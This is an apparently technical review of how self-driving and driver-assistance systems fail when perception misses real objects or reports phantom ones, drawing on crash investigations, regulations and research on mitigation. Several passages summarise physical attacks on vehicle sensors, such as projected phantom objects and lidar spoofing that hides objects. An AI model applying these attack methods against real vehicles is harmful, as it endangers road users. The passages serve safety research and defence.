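The NTSB's 2019 report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the most detailed public account of a driving system that failed to track a person ahead. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object newly classified as "other" as stationary, and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

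A tracker needs several positions of the same object to estimate its speed and direction. In Tempe, each change of class discarded those positions, so the planner had a bounding box on the road but no record of a person crossing it. This acts like a dropout even though the detections continued. Piazzoni and colleagues produced the same failure in simulation by making the tracker lose a pedestrian's identity.

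The delay greatly increased the braking required. At 44 mph, stopping before reaching her would have taken a steady 1.8 m/s² from the first detection, or 3.8 m/s² from 2.6 seconds before impact. When the system recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 8 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² limit Uber had set for automatic braking.

Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The delay used up nearly all the time left after the system had recognised a real person. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had instead braked at once at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at less than 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond.

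The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it while the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the test operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. The fixed delay and braking limit show that written rules governed at least the emergency response. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how a learned planner would behave, but a learned planner that received the same predictions would also have had no information about Herzberg's direction of travel.

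### Vehicles ahead that the car did not avoid

A more recent NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerns missed vehicles directly ahead in the lane. It covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. The agency lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and is examining whether FSD detects when glare or airborne particles such as dust have degraded its cameras' view.

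While reviewing Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". These crashes are the closest match in the public record to the long-lasting missed detections studied in simulation.

NHTSA based this finding on Tesla's data, so it is much stronger evidence than a driver's complaint. But the agency does not say how many of these additional crashes there were or how long the vehicles went undetected. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall request. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

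Glare could make missed detections persist because the sun stays in the same part of the image for many frames. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either gave no warning of degraded cameras or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an updated degradation detector might have affected three of the nine listed incidents.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the early 2024 release of version 12, the first version of FSD that Tesla described as an end-to-end neural network. NHTSA's summary does not match the crashes to software versions, so the crashes can't be counted as failures of a learned planner.

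In two other fatal crashes, investigators established only that the car did not brake. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both crashes, which involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. In San Antonio in February 2024, one hit a stationary car in its lane at 74.7 mph and killed the driver. In Philadelphia a week later, another hit a stationary car at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a second one, killing both drivers. The NTSB found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

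Both crashes happened at night, and in both a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary one. That vehicle may have hidden the obstacle until it swerved, so the tracker would have had no earlier track to continue. The high speed also left less room to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 87 metres to stop from 72.4 mph but only 34 metres from 45 mph, the speed limit at the Philadelphia site. The NTSB concluded that at the lower speed, Ford's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the harm.

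According to the NTSB, the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond what those systems could handle. The lack of braking could mean either that the sensors missed the vehicles or that the software discounted a detection. The investigators also found that both Ford drivers were inattentive and that the driver in Philadelphia was impaired. Ford has not disclosed whether the BlueCruise planner is learned.

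The same uncertainty affects a 2026 investigation of Avride, which operates robotaxis in Texas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes, all with a human operator in the driver's seat and one with an alleged minor injury. Videos show Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

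An observer outside the car cannot tell whether a planner never received the obstacle or received it and drove on, as UniAD did in simulation. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the recall concerned lane changes, merging and veering without giving way or keeping a safe distance, and did not mention failures to brake for stopped vehicles. The type of planner in Avride's system is undisclosed.

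Zoox provides the clearest admission of a dropout, though it concerns a person beside the car rather than in the lane ahead. In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it.

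Zoox confirmed the cause and updated all 270 affected vehicles within two weeks. It considered the same loss of tracking highly unlikely when the car was moving. The case shows that a dropout can be dangerous at almost zero speed, even though the braking formula would indicate no danger for a stationary car. Zoox does not disclose how long the car lost track of the person or whether the planner was learned.

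### Errors caused on purpose

In road and track experiments, researchers know when the error begins and ends, but investigators of real crashes rarely do. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed false objects to a Tesla Model X. The car slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a false pedestrian. In a separate test, a false road sign had to be visible for only about half a second to make the Tesla react, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but can't brake.

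A detector running ten times a second processes five frames in half a second, so a rule that waits for three detections would still have accepted the phantom. The experiment establishes cause and effect, which the Tesla complaints do not. But the false objects were designed to fool the system, and the software is several years old, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary shadows or roadside objects have the same effect. Tesla had not disclosed whether the part of the software that triggered the braking was learned.

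An attack that hides a real object usually has to last longer. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made objects disappear from the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 km/h. They succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Stopping from that speed within 20 metres requires a deceleration of 6.9 m/s², so by then only emergency braking could prevent a collision. The success rate measures how often the object was removed from the data, not how often the car would crash or how a learned planner would respond.

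Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested commercial sign-recognition systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and found that attacks that worked in academic studies were much less effective on most of these systems. One likely reason is that many of the systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding the sign later has no effect. This works for signs because, unlike the vehicle ahead, they do not move.

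Experiments with learned driving policies mostly take place in simulation, where crashes harm no one. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two learned end-to-end agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, in closed loop in CARLA. They blurred the camera images, distorted them or added ghost objects, and left the other sensors unaffected. The driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99 per cent.

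Sahu and colleagues varied the interval between disturbed frames from one frame to eleven (about half a second) and found that intermittent errors were enough to cause severe failures. Apollo tolerated short gaps in other tests, but it received a list of objects, whereas the agents in this study worked directly from images, which may explain the difference. The simulations used one 1,130-metre route, so they show that such failures can happen but give little idea of how common they are.

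### Official tests for false braking

Regulators have begun to test whether emergency braking systems brake when they shouldn't. US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, includes two false-activation tests at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

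Under the rule as issued, manufacturers must comply from September 2029. The NTSB notes that the rule addresses scenarios like the two BlueCruise crashes. However, its tests require the car to avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to 62 mph, and both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph. At higher speeds, up to 90 mph, the rule requires the system to brake but not to prevent the collision.

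UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, has no comparable numerical limit on false braking. It requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid emergency braking when a driver would see no imminent collision, and to demonstrate this to the approval authority in a safety assessment. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have emergency braking for vehicles ahead, and it extended the requirement to pedestrians and cyclists in July 2026.

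The braking in the Tesla complaints would not necessarily have violated either set of rules. Both apply to emergency braking, which NHTSA treated as separate from the slowdowns under cruise control. Even if the US limit applied to cruise control, it restricts only peak deceleration, not how long the braking lasts. A car could stay within the limit by braking at just under 0.25 g for three seconds and still lose about 16 mph, well within the range drivers reported.

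The US tests also use two known objects in fixed positions. They can detect a system that regularly brakes for steel plates or parked cars, but a learned detector may produce phantoms only in a particular combination of light, road surface and viewing angle. A system that braked falsely once in a thousand hours would almost certainly pass, but across 100,000 cars each driven for an hour a day, it would brake falsely about 100 times a day.

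## Training and filtering against these errors

Tests can't reveal every phantom or missed object in advance, so researchers have also tried to build planners that cope with faulty input. Most of these fixes change how readily the car responds to a reported object, so a fix for one error can make the other worse.

### Weighting objects by the detector's confidence

Bühler and colleagues designed Soft BEV (for "bird's-eye view") for planners trained by imitation. It is a top-down grid around the self-driving car, with a separate layer for each type of object or road feature. An ordinary grid has a 1 in every cell that an object covers and a 0 elsewhere. Soft BEV replaces the 1 with the detector's confidence score, so a detected car with a score of 0.9 shows up more strongly than one with a score of 0.3. A neural network turns the grid, the self-driving car's speed and a route command into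 points along a planned path.

The researchers trained the network on 175,000 frames from a rule-based driver in one CARLA town. The driver knew the true scene, but the researchers added ghost objects near the car to the network's input with 10 per cent probability. Ghosts usually received low scores and real objects high ones, which helped the policy learn from driver actions that would otherwise have been contradictory.

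The closed-loop test took place in a second town with moderate traffic. For comparison, Bühler and colleagues trained the same network on an ordinary grid without ghosts. The table gives average speed in m/s, average jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and the share of runs with a collision.

| Agent | Ghosts in the test | Speed | Jerk | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid | No | 4.2 | 20.5 | 0% |
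| Ordinary grid | Yes | 3.2 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Ordinary grid, low scores discarded | Yes | 4.0 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Soft BEV | Yes | 4.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

Phantom objects slowed the ordinary agent by about a quarter, and Soft BEV restored the full speed. Discarding low-scoring detections worked nearly as well. When the researchers shifted the score distributions so that the threshold no longer fit, the agent that discarded detections slowed to 3.9, while Soft BEV stayed at 4.2. However, only the Soft BEV agent had trained with phantom objects, so its advantage could come from its grid, its training, or both. Training an agent that used an ordinary grid with phantom objects would have shown how much of the gain came from the new grid.

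Only the agents that could disregard some reported objects had collisions. A policy that ignores faint objects may also ignore some real ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The success rates in a related test are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit 40 runs per setting. If the collision rates also come from 40 runs, 5 per cent is two collisions, and the difference between two and none could easily be due to chance. Bühler and colleagues also say the collision rates have low statistical significance.

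The average speeds exclude any time below 1 m/s, to limit the influence of traffic lights. This also excludes time spent stopped for a phantom object, so a car that stopped for one and stayed there would hardly affect the average.

The ghosts rarely lasted long enough to cause that anyway. If a ghost persists from one frame to the next with a probability of 0.8, it lasts five frames on average, and about 1.4 per cent of ghosts reach 20 frames, or two seconds at ten frames a second. Bühler and colleagues report that ghosts typically lasted two to three frames. This fits better if the probability shrinks with each frame, from 0.8 to 0.64 and so on, in which case ghosts last 2.7 frames on average and practically never reach 20.

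Each ghost also received a new score in every frame, so even a long-lasting one would have flickered between faint and strong. A detector that mistakes a roadside feature for a car is more likely to give it a similar score from frame to frame. If that score is high, Soft BEV shows a solid object in the lane and the policy should brake. The method assumes that a low score usually indicates an error, and Bühler and colleagues exclude cases where this assumption fails.

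They also assume that the detector captures every important object, so the inserted errors include no misses. Another test used a real detector, PointPillars, on simulated lidar data. With a 32-beam lidar, the Soft BEV agent collided in 5 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary grid that discarded scores below 0.5. With a 64-beam lidar, both collided in 5 per cent. The detector made its own errors, but the researchers did not measure how long those errors lasted.

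The low speed also makes this a lenient test of missed detections. If a car travelling at 4.2 m/s loses track of a stopped vehicle 18 metres ahead for two seconds, it still has 9.6 metres left and needs only about 1.5 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². This applies with ghosts switched on or off.

### Doubting vehicles that don't fit the traffic

A detector can give a phantom a high score, so *Conquering Ghosts* (Jin, Han and Wang, 2022) uses the way vehicles move in traffic to judge whether they are real. Real drivers react to one another and to the road, but phantoms do not. The network receives each vehicle's last eight positions, speeds and headings, and a map image. A *graph neural network*, which passes information between linked objects, compares each vehicle with its neighbours and produces a set of numbers describing how reliable it seems. Jin and colleagues first trained the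 graph neural network to tell phantoms from real vehicles, then trained the whole system to copy an expert's steering, throttle and brake.

The policy's score is how often its controls came close to the expert's, averaged over four definitions of "close". With three real vehicles nearby, a version trained without ghosts scored 0.72 on clean input and 0.33 when one ghost appeared. Training with up to two ghosts raised the score with one ghost to 0.67 but lowered the score on clean input to 0.57. A simpler network without relation learning, also trained with ghosts, scored about 0.5 in both cases, so relation learning helped.

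The method discounted ghosts more easily in heavier traffic. With one or two ghosts present, the score rose from 0.45 with one real vehicle to 0.67 with six. The method therefore has the least information to use on a nearly empty road. It is also limited by range, because the links between vehicles weaken with distance and disappear at 10 metres, which a car covers in half a second at 20 m/s.

A more worrying possibility is that the policy may miss real vehicles. A car that has broken down in a moving lane also behaves unlike its neighbours, and a policy that gives less weight to unusual vehicles might give less weight to that one. Jin and colleagues report no results for this case. Their test used data from CARLA but was open-loop, so a wrong decision never moved the car closer to an obstacle. The ghosts had a motion history instead of appearing for a single frame, but the paper does not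 give the time between the eight steps.

### Training with errors that last

*Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, a doctoral thesis (Turlej, 2023), comes closest to testing a learned planner against long-lasting errors in closed loop. Turlej used reinforcement learning to train three driving policies on simulated highways. Each policy received a list of vehicles and lane markings and set the acceleration and steering ten times a second. The reward favoured driving at the speed limit and penalised harsh control, short times to collision and, most heavily, crashes.

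The three policies differed only in the input they trained on. One received the true scene. Another received random noise, including missed vehicles and phantoms that lasted a single step. The third trained with errors that persisted:

- A vehicle that came into view appeared in the list only after a delay of at least 0.3 seconds.
- A vehicle already in the list had a 0.1 per cent chance of dropping out at each update. The dropout lasted max(1.47, |X|) seconds, where X comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.
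- A phantom appeared with a probability of 1.75 per cent at each update. It lasted max(0.5, |X|) seconds, this time with a standard deviation of 2.8.

The thesis describes 1.47 and 0.5 seconds as mean durations, but in its formulas they are minimums. The average dropout would then last 1.7 seconds and the average phantom 2.3 seconds, with nearly half the phantoms lasting more than two seconds. The phantoms appeared about 45 metres ahead, mostly within a metre or two of the car's line of travel, so this training concentrated on the car's own lane.

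Turlej ran each policy for 100 episodes of up to 50 seconds under each kind of error. The table gives the share of episodes that failed.

| Policy trained on | No errors | One-step errors | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scene | 3% | 48% | 84% |
| One-step errors | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Lasting errors | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Training on one-step errors nearly eliminated the failures they caused, but the policy still failed 27 per cent of the time when errors persisted. Training on persistent errors protected against both kinds. The policy trained on the true scene usually failed by swerving away from a phantom object or a vehicle reported late, then hitting the road barrier or another car. The braking calculations do not account for these steering failures.

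The policy trained on lasting errors drove more slowly and less comfortably when perception was perfect. It averaged 26.0 m/s, compared with 27.6 m/s for the policy trained on the true scene. Its acceleration or braking averaged 0.98 m/s² instead of 0.64, and it braked heavily 2.7 times per episode instead of 1.7. These figures support Turlej's description of its driving as cautious, but not as smooth.

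Reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation here because a policy that is penalized for crashing can learn the caution that an expert with perfect perception never demonstrates.

The 3 per cent failure rate appears inconsistent with the reported episode length. An episode ended after 1,000 simulation steps or a collision, so a 3 per cent failure rate implies an average length of at least 970 steps. The thesis gives 911 for the best policy under lasting errors, so at least 9 per cent of its episodes ended early. Some may have ended for speeding, which also stopped episodes in training. Even a 9 per cent failure rate would be far below 84 per cent.

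A separate test hid a slower vehicle ahead for the first two seconds. The policy trained on lasting errors failed in 6 per cent of these runs, the one trained on the true scene in 16 per cent and the one trained on one-step errors in 23 per cent. This ranking is plausible, because a policy trained only on one-step errors learns that sudden changes in its input usually vanish. But the failure rates are lower than the stated set-up implies. The vehicle starts about 30 metres ahead and the average closing speed is 15 m/s, so about half the runs should end in a collision while the vehicle is still hidden, unless the car slows down or changes lanes by chance. The actual distances or delays may have been different.

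Turlej also tested the best policy on the same error model used to train it. The model's settings were examples, not measurements of a particular detector, and most of its phantoms moved with the traffic. At 27 m/s, only about one in a hundred would start out as slow as a stationary object, so the policy rarely encountered the kind of phantom that a fixed roadside feature causes. The training combined phantoms, dropouts, and errors in speed and lane markings, so the results don't show how much it protected against each.

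### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

An end-to-end model trained in closed loop can encounter lasting errors without anyone inserting them. If it overlooks a car for two seconds, it ends up closer to that car and has to learn from the result. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models struggle with turns, notes that most training after imitation uses situations from recordings, where this can't happen.

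*Lao Siji* (2026) describes closed-loop training for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in scenes reconstructed from real drives. Across three training runs, the final policies had 44 at-fault front collisions. Twelve of these happened in right turns, including seven with standing vehicles. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. Driving too fast may therefore explain many of the collisions better than missing an object, but the paper groups them by traffic situation, which isn't enough to determine the cause.

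*CausalDrive* (2026) uses a generated world in which other vehicles react to the car. Reinforcement learning there gave DiffusionDrive a better safety score than training on expert recordings alone, because it could train on crashes that never happened on the road. The paper also reports fewer "ghost" collisions, but these are artefacts of replayed traffic that can't react to the car and don't involve phantom objects. Neither project's collision figures distinguish hitting a vehicle the model lost from hitting one it had detected, so they are weak evidence about lasting detection errors.

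### How long to wait for confirmation

Filtering takes less work than retraining. If a tracker runs at ten frames a second and reports an object only after k detections in a row, it removes every phantom that lasts fewer than k frames, but it reports real objects about k/10 seconds after they come into view.

The table shows both effects. For phantoms, it uses the constant survival probability of 0.8 from the Soft BEV example and the durations from Turlej's formula. For real objects, it gives the braking needed to avoid a stopped car that comes into view 60 or 40 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s.

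| Frames required | Delay | Short phantoms removed | Turlej's phantoms removed | Braking from 60 m | Braking from 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0% | 0% | 3.4 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 36% | 0% | 3.7 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 59% | 0% | 4.0 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
| 10 | 1 s | 87% | 28% | 5.0 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 20 | 2 s | 99% | 52% | 10 m/s² | collision |

Requiring an object to appear in ten frames removes most of the short phantoms but only about a quarter of the longer ones. By the tenth frame, avoiding a car that came into view at 40 metres takes more braking than most tyres can provide. The three-frame rule that Ganiuly and colleagues tested is a reasonable compromise for brief phantoms but does nothing against Turlej's phantoms.

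The filter also makes the car brake harder for the phantoms that get through. If a stationary phantom first appears at 60 metres and the tracker confirms it after ten frames, the car has covered 20 metres by then and must brake at 5.0 m/s² instead of 3.4.

Requiring a fixed number of frames to confirm an object ignores distance, even though the car can wait longer when the object is far away. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s. An object at 60 metres leaves 1.3 seconds before full braking becomes necessary, and an object at 40 metres leaves a third of a second. At 10 frames per second, a tracker could require up to 13 frames in the first case but only three in the second. Waiting that long, however, would turn an ordinary stop into an emergency one.

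### Planning for an object that may not exist

A planner can begin to react while it is still unsure whether an object exists. Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, propose a planner that considers two manoeuvres together, one that ignores the object and one that treats it as real. Both begin with the same short stretch of driving and then separate, and the car carries out only the shared stretch before it plans again with newer detections.

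If the object exists with probability p, and we leave aside the detector's own error rates, the planner minimises

J = (1 − p)J_A + pJ_B,

where J_A and J_B are the costs of the two plans, such as discomfort. An object with a low probability leads to slight braking, and the braking increases as p rises. The published weights also include the detector's rates of correct and false reports.

A separate rule requires that the car can always stop before the object by braking fully, however small p is. This is the main difference from Soft BEV, whose policy can drive into a real car that has a low score. Taş and Stiller's method thus reduces braking for phantoms without allowing more collisions with reported objects, as long as the car's braking and the object's position are as expected.

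In the example of the object at 60 metres, a car that holds its speed has to brake fully after 1.3 seconds. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s² extends this to 1.9 seconds and slows the car by only 2.9 m/s. If the phantom disappears within that time, the passengers hardly notice, but if it persists, the car has to brake hard, as it would for a real vehicle. Taş and Stiller expect the doubt to disappear within half a second, so they designed the planner for short phantoms. The paper contains no experiments.

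Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, extend the method to allow for uncertainty in the emergency stop itself. If σ_v and σ_a are the standard deviations of the measured speed and braking, the variance of the braking distance is approximately

σ² = (v/a)²σ_v² + (v²/(2a²))²σ_a².

At 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², uncertainties of 0.2 m/s in speed and 0.5 m/s² in braking give the stopping distance a standard deviation of 2.9 metres. Limiting the chance of overrunning to 1 per cent requires an extra margin of 6.7 metres, which cuts the waiting time in the example from 1.3 seconds to 1 second. Neither version of the planner is learned. Taş and colleagues tested the planner in a real car at junctions and in simulation, and found it more comfortable than planners that commit to a single manoeuvre.

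These planners need the detector to report an object with at least some probability, so they can't help with a car the detector misses entirely. *Is Anyone There?* (Packer, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of that problem with a learned model that predicts which unseen vehicles might soon come into view, depending on what the self-driving car does next. The car can then edge forward for a better view while keeping a plan in case a hidden vehicle appears. In closed-loop driving tasks designed around hidden vehicles, the method achieved the best possible performance, while methods that ignored unseen vehicles drove either too aggressively or too cautiously.

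Moving forward reveals a vehicle hidden behind a truck, but may not reveal one that the detector misses in plain view. Packer and colleagues also train their model on recorded observations instead of the true scene, so it can learn that vehicles sometimes appear suddenly, but not that a vehicle was present if the detector never reported it.

### Monitoring for failures that matter

A planner could also change its behaviour when it receives a signal that perception has failed. Yan and colleagues' car-following controller, designed for random misses, works this way. In their continuous-time example, it responds to distance and relative speed while it detects the car ahead. During a miss, it ignores distance and responds more strongly to relative speed. This requires a signal that the car is still there. An empty object list doesn't provide one, so another component has to detect the miss.

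*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a learned monitor that evaluates whether a missed object makes the current plan unsafe. If it does, SPARQ searches a set of alternatives for a better plan. The paper assumes that another monitor has already found the missed object and estimated its position and speed.

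SPARQ's training data came from real drives in Las Vegas. The examples were made by removing a vehicle from a scene, running a rule-based planner on what remained, and scoring the plans with the vehicle put back. From these examples, SPARQ learned to classify plans as safe, risky or critical. It can assess about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, roughly half the time the original rule-based calculation took.

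On held-out scenes, SPARQ found 92 per cent of the critical plans, and 72 per cent of its critical warnings were correct. A more cautious method, which treats a plan as unsafe if it enters any area the missed vehicle could reach, found 99 per cent of the critical plans, but only 30 per cent of its warnings were correct, and it often left stopping as the only acceptable plan.

The share of correct warnings would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where critical misses are rarer. Chakraborty and colleagues report an overall false-positive rate of 8.1 per cent. If that rate applied to critical warnings and only one reported miss in 100 was critical, about nine in ten warnings would be false. The tests also scored individual plans in an open loop, so they don't show whether a car would recover from a dropout that had already lasted two seconds.

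The first monitor remains the harder part because it is in effect another detector, and it can fail to report a missed car or report one that isn't there. SPARQ's training treats every report as true. When there was no vehicle near the reported position, the researchers added one to the scene before scoring the plans. A false report would therefore act as a phantom, and SPARQ could recommend more than braking. In one published example, with a kerb on one side and another vehicle on the other, it recommended leaving the road to get past the missed car.
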